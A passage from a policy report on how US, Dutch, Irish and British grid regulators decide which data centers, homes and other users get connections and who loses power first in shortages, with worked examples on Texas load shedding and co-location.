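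FERC listed five issues for the operators to address. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* fills in much of the detail:

1. **Applications and studies.** FERC thinks a study should take no more than 60 to 90 days. Applicants would have to meet tougher readiness requirements as it proceeds and disclose similar requests elsewhere. Operators also have to address whether better use of existing lines could replace an upgrade, for instance by letting a line carry more power in cool weather.
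2. **Costs.** Operators would publish the estimated cost of upgrades for each large load. A customer would have to guarantee a minimum payment, so that others do not pay for a line to a data center that never opens.
3. **Co-location and on-site generation.** Operators would set clear terms for data centers at power plants and limit how far a large site can subtract its own generation when calculating what it owes for transmission.
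4. **Flexible service.** Large loads that can cut back would get services like the three FERC ordered for co-located sites in PJM.
5. **Generation near a large load.** A new power plant within two substations of the data center it serves would get its own, faster study.

The orders apply to new commercial or industrial sites that draw at least 50 MW and connect at more than 69 kilovolts, though operators may propose different definitions. They don't cover housing developments, and none of the five issues involves reserving substation capacity for homes. Households may still benefit if more data centers choose flexible service or drop out earlier. But a utility that completes a data center's study in 90 days can also commit spare capacity sooner, before a homebuilder has asked for any.

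FERC told the operators not to disrupt existing agreements and to allow time to finish those that were nearly complete. Developers needed that assurance because they may already have bought land and equipment. As a result, many of the data centers closest to opening will connect on the old terms.

White & Case also points to a legal weakness. FERC drew most of its evidence from a national rulemaking, so it is unclear whether it has enough evidence about each region to support six separate findings. The orders also leave out utilities that do not belong to a regional grid operator, including many in the Southeast and West, although FERC encouraged them to propose similar reforms.

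### SPP's faster route

FERC identified SPP as the operator that already had a fast process. In January 2026 it accepted SPP's rules for "high-impact large loads", meaning sites of at least 50 MW on its higher-voltage lines or at least 10 MW on lines of 69 kilovolts or less. The lower threshold is sensible because 10 MW can seriously burden a small rural line.

These sites go through a more demanding study than ordinary loads. Once connected, they must send SPP an hourly forecast of their demand and let the transmission operator disconnect them remotely. They may not raise or lower their demand by more than 20 MW a minute, so a 400 MW data center needs at least 20 minutes to reach full power from zero.

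A developer can connect a data center sooner by pairing it with a new power plant no more than two substations away. The plant's owner may apply at any time, instead of waiting for the next group of generators, and SPP studies the application in 90 days. A second study, if SPP needs one, takes another 30 to 60 days. SPP can work quickly because it looks mainly at the local area and because the plant may produce only as much as the data center expects to use each hour, except in an emergency.

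SPP doubles the usual application fees and security deposits for the faster process, and the study deposit can reach $500,000. The paired plant does not get priority over generators in the regular queue and cannot add to their costs or trigger new studies for them. This helps protect households, which depend on some of those generators.

The weak point is that the plant's special connection ends five years after the plant starts operating, and the owner has to apply through the regular process to keep it. The data center will probably want power for much longer. If the plant closes or cannot get a new connection in time, the rest of the region may have to supply a site that SPP admitted quickly because it had its own plant.

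SPP also has a conditional service for large loads, which FERC approved in 2026. Under this service, a data center can connect earlier if it accepts interruptions while it waits for firm service.

### What the grid operators proposed in November

FERC let operators ask for up to 90 more days, which moved the main round of filings to mid-November. MISO had started filing its own proposals earlier in the fall. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, reports that five operators submitted major changes. They did not settle on one rule for who connects first.

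| Grid operator | Status on December 5, 2026 | Study time | How a data center can get ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPP | FERC accepted the rules in January | 90 days for a paired power plant | Bring a new plant within two substations |
| MISO | Proposed by early October | 120 days | Pair more than 200 MW of load with new generation in the same zone |
| ISO New England | Filed November 13, to begin June 2027 | 90 days, longer for complex cases | Accept cuts when power is expensive |
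| PJM | Filed November 16 | About a year, with generation | Prove readiness early, or accept limits on service |

PJM's Fast Energization proposal is the largest change. PJM (2026) would study large loads and new power plants together and cut the projected time from two years to one. It would ask for money and proof of readiness earlier, after a quick first analysis gives developers an idea of what their connection involves. States would also see the cost of the upgrades that data centers make necessary, which they need to know before they can charge it to data centers.

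Some data center customers object to the plan. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, calls it a "mega queue" that would slow both new power plants and new customers. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members want power quickly, but the objection is plausible. Large loads in PJM do not currently wait in a regional queue, and a one-year review is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind for loads. But studying a data center without the plants that will supply it can produce a fast but wrong answer. PJM would have to show that the combined study takes only a year.

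A slow queue can also help or hurt households. Delaying data centers keeps demand down and leaves more power for everyone else, while delaying power plants keeps supply down and prices high. A combined queue can do both at once, so the effect on household bills depends on whether data centers or power plants connect faster.

ISO New England's proposal relies more on flexibility. Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) reports that a data center would get firm service only when its network upgrades are complete and it has brought new generating capacity. Until then, it could take interim service for seven years or until the upgrades are ready, whichever is longer. It could also choose non-firm service. Customers on interim or non-firm service would have to reduce some or all of their draw when the local power price rose above $250 per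 megawatt-hour.

Prices in New England currently pass that level in about 1% of hours, or around 88 hours a year. A price trigger has an advantage over an emergency order, because data centers start cutting back before the grid is in danger. But the number of hours could multiply if many new data centers pushed prices up. ISO New England would also leave out interim and non-firm loads when it calculates how much generating capacity the region must have, so households would not pay for plants to stand by for those loads.

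The firm option still lacks detailed rules on bringing new capacity, which ISO New England's *Large Loads Integration Key Project* says will follow in 2027. The region has some time because data centers have not yet arrived there in large numbers.

MISO has proposed a faster review for power plants at the same substation as the load they supply, with support from Google and the utility Xcel (Howland, 2026, *Google, Xcel, others back MISO’s ‘zero injection’ large-load proposal*). Its separate 120-day process only requires the plant and the load to be in the same zone, which is usually a state (Howland, 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). They could be hundreds of miles apart, so the study also has to check the lines between them.

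Clean energy groups and some states oppose the 120-day process, saying it lacks protections for ratepayers and favors utilities that own their power plants over independent producers (Howland, 2026, *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO’s large load-generation study plan*). A utility that owns plants and also serves the data center can prepare both halves of the application itself. An independent producer has to find a customer and work with the local utility, which may be its competitor. If the process shuts out cheaper plants, households could pay more for power even though the data center connected quickly.

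The remaining operators have less to copy. FERC acknowledged that CAISO does not offer the standard transmission services found elsewhere. NYISO (2026) told its members that its application process might need improvement and that FERC wanted applications accepted at any time, nonrefundable fees, and readiness tests that become stricter during the study. Howland (2026) found in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that operators other than PJM had concentrated on flexibility, bring-your-own-capacity rules and cost transparency.

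Some proposals cover how data centers behave after they connect. On July 22, 2026, a routine disturbance on the transmission system caused nearly 3.9 GW of data centers in PJM to switch to their own generators. PJM (2026) called it the largest such transfer in its history and said these events had affected voltage and frequency well beyond Virginia. When that much demand disappears at once, the grid suddenly has too much power, which can be as much of a problem for households as data centers drawing too much. In November, PJM filed a second proposal that would require data centers to stay connected through such disturbances. MISO had proposed its own reliability requirements in September, with a separate category for sites that have at least 25 MW of computing equipment (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*).

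FERC has not ruled on the November filings. The energy research group RMI says responses are due around December 15. PJM asked FERC to accept comments for 60 days, until mid-January, and to decide within 120 days, by about March 16, 2027.

### Batch Zero in Texas

ERCOT is not subject to the June orders, but it had the same problem with studying projects separately. When hundreds of large loads apply at once, the study for one quickly goes out of date as nearby projects are approved, change size or withdraw. With Batch Zero, its first group study, ERCOT is trying to avoid this by studying the projects together.

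ERCOT's process also tests whether projects are ready. ERCOT tests other projects against the capacity left after base-load projects, so a developer whose project qualifies as base load has a large advantage over one that only applied early.

The security requirement should reduce the number of remaining projects. At $50,000 per megawatt, the 205 GW that appeared eligible in July would require about $10 billion in guarantees if every project remained. Even so, more projects may remain than the grid can serve, and some developers will have to accept less power than they requested or wait for new lines.

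The delay caused by the governor's audit gives existing households some short-term relief, because fewer large sites can switch on. But Texas also needs the results to decide which lines to build, and starting a line a year late will probably delay its completion by a year. Data centers already under construction could then be ready before the equipment meant to keep them from crowding out other users.

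Batch Zero also does little for a homebuilder held up by the local substation. It covers sites of 75 MW or more and the high-voltage network that serves them. Smaller data centers can keep connecting through their utilities, and they are more likely to need the same local equipment as houses. If each home peaks at 5 kW, a 40 MW data center takes as much peak capacity as 8,000 homes.

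## Ranking connections by public need in the Netherlands, Ireland and Britain

Dutch connection rules, unlike US ones, put a hospital ahead of a data center because much of the country's grid is full. Landelijk Actieprogramma Netcongestie's *Derde voortgangsrapportage* (2026), a progress report from the national grid congestion program, counts 15,014 requests from large users waiting for power from regional network operators at the end of 2025, up from 11,922 a year earlier. Large users are those with connections of more than about 55 kilowatts, so the count includes schools and small factories as well as data centers.

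Ireland and Britain have no general ranking of this kind. Ireland sets conditions that apply only to data centers. Britain plans a list of favored projects, some of which will be data centers.

### How the Dutch ranking works

The Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), the Dutch regulator, writes the ranking, and network operators apply it wherever the grid is congested. According to ACM's *Giving priority to projects that contribute to major social objectives remains possible*, an activity qualifies for priority only if going without extra power would seriously threaten national security, key public services or the functioning of Dutch society. It must also serve a major public interest in the Netherlands and have no realistic alternative elsewhere in the European Union. Unlike primary schools, most data centers would probably fail the last test, because a company can often serve Dutch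 users from servers in another EU country.

Projects that free up room on the grid rank above everything else, even hospitals. Wolbers (2026), in *Warmte en prioriteringskader*, a presentation for ACM, sets out the full order:

| Rank | Who qualifies | Order within the rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Congestion softeners | Projects that create room for others, such as some batteries | Most effective first |
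| 2. Security | Hospitals, family doctors, police, defense, drinking water companies | Order of application |
| 3. Basic needs | Housing, schools, public transport, heating, telecommunications | Order of application |
| No priority | Everyone else, generally including data centers | Order of application |

Applicants have to prove that they belong in a category. For the second and third ranks, the network operator decides within 20 working days, and ACM settles disputes. The operator also checks whether a proposed battery would help, because one that charges at the wrong time makes congestion worse. If applicants propose more batteries than the grid needs, the operator picks the most cost-effective.

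Priority moves an applicant up the list but doesn't increase the power available, so a hospital at the front still has to wait if the cable to its neighborhood is full.

### The court case and the current version

ACM introduced its first ranking in 2024, and the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal struck it down on March 11, 2025. The tribunal agreed that ACM could rank applicants but found that it had prepared the decision carelessly and justified it poorly, as Loyens & Loeff's *CBb rejects prioritising the ACM for electricity transport* explains. The organizations that appealed included NS Reizigers, which runs most of the country's passenger trains. The tribunal let the ranking stand until January 1, 2026, to give ACM time to write a better one.

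The current version took effect on December 31, 2025. ACM kept the same three categories but added many activities to them, including public transport. After the ruling, Stijn Grove, director of the Dutch Data Center Association, had predicted that a properly reasoned list would include data centers, perhaps near the top, according to Computable's *Nieuwe hoop voor datacenters op prioriteit bij toegang tot stroomnet* (2025). ACM added telecommunications but gave data centers no category of their own.

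### How housing lost a hidden advantage

The new ranking gives housing formal priority over data centers, yet many homebuilders are worse off than before. Until July 2026, network operators reserved capacity for future small users, mostly homes and small businesses. Hospitals and schools that needed large connections had to join the waiting list, so homes came ahead of them because of connection size.

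ACM objected that the size of a connection has nothing to do with its value to society. On July 1, 2026, large and small users joined a single queue. In *Negatieve gevolgen van extra provinciale regels inzake netcongestie voor woningbouw* (Mooiman, Kops and Boekholt-O’Sullivan, 2026), the housing minister told members of parliament that homes still rank ahead of the many users that are not on the list. But homes now rank behind hospitals and batteries.

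The operators are phasing out the old reservations. From July, they were to offer the reserved capacity at first only to priority applicants. Ministerie van KGG, then the ministry in charge of energy, expected the new system to take full effect on January 1, 2027.

Developers rushed to apply before the July deadline. By September they had requested connections for about 600,000 homes planned for the next three years, and the grid had no room for almost half of them, according to Hart van Nederland's *Geen plek op stroomnet voor honderdduizenden nieuwbouwwoningen* (2026). Requests for small connections had more than doubled in a year. The homes that did fit come to roughly 100,000 a year, the government's target. So the 600,000 figure probably overstates how many homes the grid is delaying, much as the Texas queue overstates demand from data centers.

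Since October 1, municipalities have also been able to apply for planned homes and schools up to 10 years before completion, even if they have not chosen a developer. If every town applied on the first morning, a project due in 2035 could end up ahead of one due in 2028. Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Voorzienings- en leveringszekerheid energie* (2026), a June letter to parliament, describes a plan to prevent this by having municipalities submit their projects, for the first few weeks, in order of the year construction starts.

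The municipalities were not reassured, and in July their association, VNG, predicted fewer homes and a "very chaotic situation" (*Teleurstelling eerder aanvragen*, 2026). It complained, among other things, that network operators wanted down payments from towns much as they did from other applicants. Down payments discourage private developers from speculating, but they can also discourage a small town from reserving power for a school it certainly needs.

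Reports from the fall suggest that the shortage is serious. In Nieuws.nl's *Stroomnet overvol* (2026), the homebuilders' association said that even homes already sold often could not get power on time. Real estate agents saw grid congestion delay about a quarter of housing projects, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vol stroomnet vertraagt steeds meer woningbouwprojecten* (2026). In November, EenVandaag's *Weer bouwen als Nederland van het 'stikstofslot' gaat?* (2026) reported that some areas had stopped new connections altogether.

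Builders and agents have an interest in making the problem sound urgent. In February, members of parliament asked about 10,000 finished homes left empty for lack of a connection. The housing minister answered in April that the number was unfamiliar and that the ministry knew of only a few such projects. Data centers are not the main cause everywhere. According to the national program, peak demand is rising partly because of heat pumps and electric cars, which belong largely to the households the ranking is meant to help.

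### Whether the Dutch ranking changed who got power

The best figures are from 2025, when the old ranking still applied. The number of waiting requests that claimed priority rose from 739 to 1,223 during the year. About a quarter of the original 739 were gone by the end of it, either because the applicants got power or because they gave up. Regional operators freed enough capacity that year to grant about 5% of all requests from large users. Priority applicants may well have done better than others, but these figures don't measure the difference.

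Other measures had clearer results. TenneT, which runs the national high-voltage grid, cut its list of requests from 279 to 210 in 2025. It removed projects with no realistic economic prospects and offered almost 50 customers contracts that restricted when they could use the grid. Some developers had been applying at several substations at once to improve their chances.

Engineers also found capacity that the operators didn't know they had. In Oostzaan, near Amsterdam, a detailed study found 180 MW, enough to connect all 271 applicants in the local queue, so their ranking no longer mattered. In the province of Zeeland, a new calculation and more flexible use of the grid helped at least 173 large customers.

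### Ireland: data centers must bring their own supply

Data centers used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 21% in 2023, according to the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). They accounted for 85% of the growth in demand over those years. Most are around Dublin, so they strain the local network as well as the national supply.

In 2021 the CRU told grid operators to judge data center applications partly by location and by whether the developer could generate its own power. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then largely stopped offering new connections to data centers in the Dublin area. Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain* calls this a "moratorium style approach".

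Data centers kept growing despite the restriction, because those with contracts could go on building and adding servers. Their share of Ireland's electricity demand reached 22% in 2024, according to ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. GridBeyond's *CRU invites views on data centre connections* cites a projection that existing contracts alone could raise it to 30% by 2030. The restriction mainly protected early companies from later competitors. Households benefited only to the extent that new data centers stayed away.

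The CRU replaced the 2021 rules on December 12, 2025. The new policy covers all new applications from data centers and nobody else, Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) notes, so a drug factory that wants the same amount of power does not have to meet it. The main tests apply to sites above 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 MW. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists them:

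- The developer must provide new dispatchable generation, meaning supply that can run when the grid needs it, on or near the site.
- It must provide new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of the data center's annual demand.
- The grid company must consider whether the location is short of power or network capacity.

Batteries can count toward the first requirement, but the plant or battery has to match the data center's demand, as The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports.

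These conditions are expensive to meet. The developer of a data center that peaks at 100 MW and uses 788,000 MWh a year would need about 630,000 MWh of new renewable power annually. Supplying that from wind would take about 240 MW of turbines, if they average 30% of their maximum output. The developer would also need 100 MW of dispatchable supply.

Households could benefit from the dispatchable supply because it takes part in the wider electricity market, but how much they benefit depends heavily on the kind of supply. A 100 MW battery that lasts four hours can help on a winter evening but is nearly useless in a windless week. A gas plant can run all week, but it burns a fuel Ireland is trying to use less of.

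Under the Irish policy, a developer that can pay for the required generation may still get a connection, so data centers aren't ranked below homes. The policy is only a year old, and developers will probably need several years to build the plants and wind farms, so it can't have changed the supply available to households much yet.

### Britain: from west London to AI Growth Zones

In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that large new housing projects in the west London boroughs of Hillingdon, Ealing and Hounslow might have to wait until as late as 2035 for enough electricity. Data centers had already secured much of the spare capacity. They had clustered there partly because major fiber-optic cables run along the M4 motorway.

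The data centers had broken no rule, because they had applied first and the network companies had no duty to set aside power for homes. Some housing projects later got connections in stages, so builders could start before the network had room for a whole development.

Since then the national queue has grown much longer. Computer Weekly reports that the capacity of projects with connection offers rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. By comparison, Britain's peak demand on February 11, 2026, was 45 GW. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid, identified about 140 data centers in the queue, totaling 50 GW. Only 71 of them, totaling 20 GW, had a financial commitment and a final decision to invest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *The new race for power*. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has since put the total for data centers at around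 73 GW.

techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* explains that a new power plant in Britain had to be both "ready" and "needed" to keep its place in the connection queue, while a project that used power, such as a data center, only had to be ready. Ofgem and the government now want to change this.

Ofgem would first make it harder to hold a place in the connection queue without building. Its *Curate* (2026) proposes a commitment fee for data centers and a series of milestones they would have to meet. Like the security deposits in Texas, these measures sort developers by how serious they are and how much money they have, not by whether the country needs their projects.

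The government would then publish a list of the projects it considers strategically important, and these would go to the front of the queue as capacity became available. The UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* proposes reserving capacity for them and reallocating it from other projects. AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for large AI data centers, are among those that could benefit. Ministers have the legal power to make such changes until December 2028, according to CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026).

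This could put some data centers ahead of nearly everyone else. techUK reports that the government wants to favor projects that create high-quality jobs and wider economic benefits. A housing development might offer those too, but most homes connect to local distribution networks, and HSF Kramer's *UK grid connections reform* (2026) notes that demand on those networks is outside the reformed process for now. Giving data centers priority can still affect homes, because a local substation gets its power from the same transmission network as a Growth Zone.

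It is not yet clear whom the reforms would help. In March 2026 the British government consulted on its plans for strategic projects, and Ofgem's consultation on the fee and milestones closed on September 16.

### Whether need is a better rule than waiting in line

The town in the previous section has 300 MW of spare grid capacity. Developer A applied first, for 300 MW, but has no tenant. Developer C applied last, for 250 MW, and a homebuilder needs 20 MW. Under the Dutch ranking, the homes get their 20 MW, and A can take the remaining 280 MW because it applied before the other data centers. Under the Irish policy, A would also have to pay for power plants and would probably drop out. If the British government adopted its plan and put C's site in an AI Growth Zone, C would get its 250 MW first. That would leave 50 MW for everyone else, and the homes would not be guaranteed any of it.

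The strongest reason to rank applicants is that how early they apply is a poor measure of how much they need the power. A data center company can employ people to file applications all over Europe, while a town may not know for years where its next school will go. The company can also usually build somewhere else. People can also challenge an open ranking. The old Dutch practice of reserving power for small users was also a ranking, but nobody had to justify putting a house before a hospital.

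Any list will still produce some strange results. A hospital gets priority in the Netherlands, but an outside data center that stores its patient records generally doesn't, even though the hospital may not be able to work without it. Grove similarly warned that critical digital services would be slower to expand. ACM considered a hardship clause for cases that the list handles badly, but its *Tweede adviesvraag aan MKGG codebesluit prioriteringsruimte* points out that such a clause must not become arbitrary, and that moving one applicant up makes another wait longer. ACM was still studying exceptions in July 2026.

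A list also invites lobbying. ACM received 106 responses to its draft, and nearly every organization that needs power can describe itself as essential. In *Ontwerp codebesluit prioriteringsruimte transportverzoeken 2025* (2025), the consumer association Consumentenbond worried that households wanting to replace gas heating could wait for years. The final version gives priority to connection upgrades for individual homes as well as to new housing. Adding these upgrades and public transport may have been right, but each addition makes priority slightly less useful to those who already had it. The network operators' response to the draft, Netbeheer Nederland's *Zienswijze NBNL ontwerpbesluit maatschappelijk prioriteren*, warned that if priority applicants outnumber the available places, some will still have to wait. That seems to have happened with housing within months.

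The British plan shows a more basic risk for households. Once a government can rank users by need, it can decide that the country needs AI more than it needs homes in a particular place. Under first come, first served, a homebuilder who applies early at least has a claim that ministers can't easily take away. The Dutch ranking is safer for households mainly because an independent regulator writes it and has to defend its choices in court.

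Ranking can also leave grid capacity unused. If a Dutch town reserves capacity for homes due in 2036, a nearby factory may spend years waiting for it. The operator could lend the capacity to a data center in the meantime, but would need a reliable way to take it back before the residents moved in.

Grid operators can also use spare capacity by offering contracts for the quieter hours. An April letter from Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat cites a study by the consultancy DNV, which found that about 60% of TenneT's high-voltage capacity is available to users, with the rest held back for faults and maintenance. Users take up about 53% on a cold winter evening, which leaves little room, but only about 30% on average outside the peak. Dutch operators had 142 contracts for fixed blocks of time in 2025, up from 41 a year earlier. A data center could take one without delaying any home's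 connection, but only if it were willing to cut back on winter evenings, when households need the grid most.

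## Deciding who loses power first in a shortage

Utilities designed their emergency power cuts for neighborhoods. A utility can black out a thousand houses by opening one switch, but a data center with its own substation may not be on the list of lines to cut. Texas changed this for new data centers in 2025. PJM wanted to go further by making many new data centers lose power before anyone else, but FERC rejected the plan.

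### From a warning to a blackout

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current, which US grids hold at 60 cycles a second, starts to fall. If it falls too far, power plants disconnect to protect their equipment, and the shortage can become a blackout across the whole region. To prevent that, grid operators deliberately cut power to some customers, which is called load shedding.

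The details vary by region, but an emergency usually begins with a warning. When the grid operator sees from the weather forecast that reserves will be thin, it tells power plants to postpone maintenance and may ask the public to use less electricity.

The operator then turns to demand response, in which customers agree in advance to use less power in exchange for payment. Most of the reductions come from factories and other businesses, though some households take part. Under the Texas Administrative Code, ERCOT may normally spend up to $75 million in 12 months on one such program, Emergency Response Service. It may spend another $25 million to renew contracts if emergencies use them up.

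If supply is still short, the operator orders load shedding. It gives each utility a number of megawatts to cut, usually based on the utility's share of demand, and the utility chooses which circuits to shut off. A circuit is a local line from a substation, and it may serve a thousand or more homes along with shops and offices. The utility opens a circuit's breaker, cutting power to everyone on the line for perhaps half an hour, then restores service and moves on to another circuit. These rotating outages are often called rolling blackouts.

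Because a breaker cuts off everyone on the line, utilities generally don't cut circuits that serve hospitals, emergency call centers or water plants. A house beside a hospital may therefore keep its power all day while one two streets away loses it repeatedly. Utilities usually don't spare a house because a resident depends on a breathing machine. Texans with such equipment can register with their utility, but registration doesn't guarantee them power. Their homes are spread over so many circuits that a utility sparing all of them might have few left to cut.

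In February 2021, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut as much as 20,000 MW during a winter storm. After exempting circuits that served critical customers, some utilities had too few left to rotate the outages, so the same homes stayed dark for days. Utilities also cut power to natural gas equipment that supplied power plants, which made the shortage worse. An inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards, found that most of the gas facilities it surveyed had no protection from ordered outages.

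Large data centers often avoid rotating outages because they connect at high voltage, not through the neighborhood circuits that utilities switch off in turn. To cut off a data center, a utility needs a separate switch, a procedure for using it and clear authority to do so.

### How many homes each rule would save

Suppose demand in a region reaches 100 GW on a hot evening and supply is 6 GW short. The region's 16 million homes are using 2.5 kW each, or 40 GW in total. Data centers are using 10 GW, and shops, offices, factories and all other customers are using the remaining 50 GW.

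If every group loses the same 6% of its power, households lose 2.4 GW, enough to black out 960,000 homes. If data centers are cut first, they can cover the whole 6 GW shortage and still have 4 GW, so no home loses power.

The rule may cover only some data centers, for example because it exempts older ones. If the covered sites draw 3 GW, shutting them down still leaves a shortage of 3 GW. The remaining users, who draw 97 GW, share that shortage in proportion to their use. Households lose 40 × 3/97, or about 1.24 GW, which blacks out about 495,000 homes.

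| Rule | Power data centers lose | Homes dark at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities cannot cut off data centers | None | About 1,067,000 |
| Everyone takes an equal cut | 0.6 GW | 960,000 |
| 3 GW of data centers goes first, then equal cuts | About 3.2 GW | About 495,000 |
| All data centers go first | 6 GW | None |

If the shortage lasted four hours and the utilities moved the blackouts to new circuits every hour, equal cuts would black out a total of 3.84 million homes over the evening, each for an hour. The real number would probably be higher, because this example doesn't exempt hospitals or other critical users from the cuts.

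The rule's effect also depends on whether data centers comply. If a third of the 3 GW failed to shut down, about 653,000 homes would lose power instead of 495,000. But a data center that loses grid power doesn't necessarily stop working, because most large ones have backup generators, while very few houses do.

### What Texas requires of new data centers

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which also made connection requests more expensive, requires ERCOT to ensure that utilities have a procedure for cutting power in an emergency to each new customer that connects at transmission voltage. The utility must install any equipment it needs for this before the customer connects, and must coordinate the cut with the customer as far as feasible.

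A data center of any size must be ready to shut down if it connects at transmission voltage. That includes a 40 MW facility, even though the law's connection standards generally start at 75 MW.

The duty applies only to customers that connect after December 31, 2025. It also leaves out two kinds of customer:

- industrial sites that Texas law classes as critical because losing power there would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition
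- natural gas facilities that the state has designated as critical, which avoids repeating one of the mistakes of 2021

This part of the law requires procedures "to allow the load to be curtailed during firm load shed", the stage at which households also lose power. It doesn't require data centers to lose power first, so it is weaker than news reports often suggest when they describe the law as letting Texas disconnect data centers to protect homes. In the example above, it would move Texas from the first row of the table toward the second, but only for new sites. If the law covered every data center, about 107,000 homes would avoid an outage.

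A separate provision can require data centers to draw less grid power before homes are cut off. It covers sites subject to the 75 MW connection standards whose backup generators can supply at least half of their demand but cannot send power to the grid. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the emergency services it buys in the market, it may have the utility order these sites to run their generators or cut their use. Both reduce demand on the grid, so ERCOT may need to black out fewer neighborhoods.

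Under the 50% threshold, a data center whose generators could carry 60% of its demand is subject to the order, while one whose generators could carry 40% is not, even though turning it off would help the grid just as much. Most companies probably wouldn't give up backup power to avoid an occasional order, because they need it for ordinary outages. But a company running AI training, which it can pause and restart, might decide it needs very little backup.

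The law also leaves pollution rules in place. Many backup generators burn diesel, and their permits may limit the hours they can run. A site that has used up those hours would have to cut its demand instead of switching to generators.

The exemption for older data centers should matter less over time. The 17 large loads that ERCOT was holding back in August would presumably count as new. If even a tenth of ERCOT's queue gets built, most of the data center demand in Texas will have arrived after the cutoff date.

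### The paid program

The same law requires the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) to have ERCOT create a program that pays large loads to cut back before an emergency. The PUCT's presentation on the law lists this program separately from the duty to be ready for load shedding (Public Utility Commission of Texas, 2025). Joining the program is voluntary, but a data center that connected after 2025 cannot opt out of the duty.

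Only sites of at least 75 MW can take part. They compete to offer reductions in demand, get at least 24 hours' notice and must stay off until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely bring them back. The Texas Legislature excluded customers that already cut back when power is expensive, such as many cryptocurrency mines. Otherwise ERCOT could pay a mine to switch off when it would have done so anyway. Customers in another emergency or reserve program cannot join either.

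The PUCT's proposed rule for the program, 25.521, caps offers at $5,000 per megawatt-hour and gives a figure of $54 million a year. At the highest price, $54 million would buy 10,800 MWh, or 1 GW of reductions for nearly 11 hours. That could help Texas through a couple of evenings when power is short. In a freeze as severe as the one in 2021, the money would run out within an hour if ERCOT relied on the program for all 20,000 MW of reductions.

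The notice period also limits the program. Forecasters can usually predict a freeze a day ahead, but large power plants break down without 24 hours' warning.

Texas regulators were still developing the program when they reported to the governor in July 2026, PUCT chairman Thomas Gleeson wrote (Weber, 2026, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*). They were also asking lawmakers for more authority over data centers.

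Households may resent paying a data center to use less power if it helped cause the shortage. But payment can persuade older data centers, which don't have to be ready for load shedding, to take part, and it gets the reductions before anyone is in danger. A small budget for older sites seems easier to defend than paying new ones for reductions the state could have made a condition of connecting.

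### Two data centers behind one wind farm

Texas has stricter rules for a new data center that shares a grid connection with an existing power plant. The data center takes electricity that the plant used to send to other customers, so Senate Bill 6 requires the PUCT's approval. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement, and the PUCT then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or set conditions. If the PUCT doesn't act within those 60 days, the arrangement goes ahead.

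Docket 59220 was the first major test. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes a plan by the AI infrastructure company Crusoe, in partnership with Google, to build a 260 MW data center beside the 265.5 MW Goodnight wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. Crusoe already had approval for a separate 265 MW data center there, on the condition that it could shut down within 30 minutes in an emergency.

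ERCOT wanted the same condition for the second data center. The two sites together would then have to give up about 525 MW, roughly twice what the wind farm can produce. Crusoe, the wind farm's owner, and Ensign, which took over the second data center, called this double-counting. They argued that the law let the state make up for the power the grid lost from the wind farm, and that the first data center's shutdown already did so.

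The PUCT sided with ERCOT in July 2026 because shutting down only the first data center could leave the second drawing power from the grid during an emergency. Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 MW when an emergency begins. With both data centers running at full power, the site uses 525 MW and takes 325 MW from the grid. If only the first shuts down, the second uses all the wind power and still takes 60 MW from the grid. If both shut down, the 200 MW goes to other customers, as it did before either data center existed. With no wind, the second data center alone would take 260 MW from the grid.

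ERCOT also worried that, under the rule Crusoe wanted, a company could put a 1,000 MW data center next to a 50 MW power plant and claim that it had to give up only 50 MW in an emergency.

The order has several practical terms:

- The second data center must disconnect completely within 30 minutes of an instruction, without payment.
- ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable".
- The data center may not join any paid program for reducing demand.
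- The owners must ask the PUCT to review the conditions three to five years after the order.

Utility Dive adds that the shutdown may require physically opening a breaker, and that the operator can volunteer to respond within 10 minutes. A 10-minute response would help when a power plant fails suddenly, because 30 minutes can be too long to wait.

A less obvious term protects nearby households by excluding the data centers from the demand that determines how much two local electric cooperatives must cut during load shedding. If the data centers counted, the cooperatives might have to black out more of their rural members because a data center had moved in.

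Crusoe raised a serious concern that fast shutdowns could damage servers and lose data. The PUCT answered that the developer had accepted this risk in exchange for a quicker connection. White & Case reports that Ensign also objected to the ban on paid programs, because it would deprive ERCOT of large loads it could control when the grid was under stress. The ban makes sense for emergency cuts, since the data center has to make those anyway. It is harder to justify for services the site could provide on ordinary days, and excluding the site from them could leave ERCOT with fewer options before an emergency starts.

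Power companies and the natural gas producer BKV warned that the conditions would discourage developers from building beside power plants. The PUCT's staff said the companies had no standing in the case, and the final order did not address their arguments. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that these projects could still go ahead but would essentially need enough backup power to run without the grid for a meaningful time. He called that an untested assumption and suggested watching Amazon and Vistra's application to build a data center campus at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant.

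That case could matter more than the wind farm did because a nuclear plant runs nearly all the time. If a data center uses the plant's output and doesn't shut down in an emergency, other customers lose power they could have counted on.

### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

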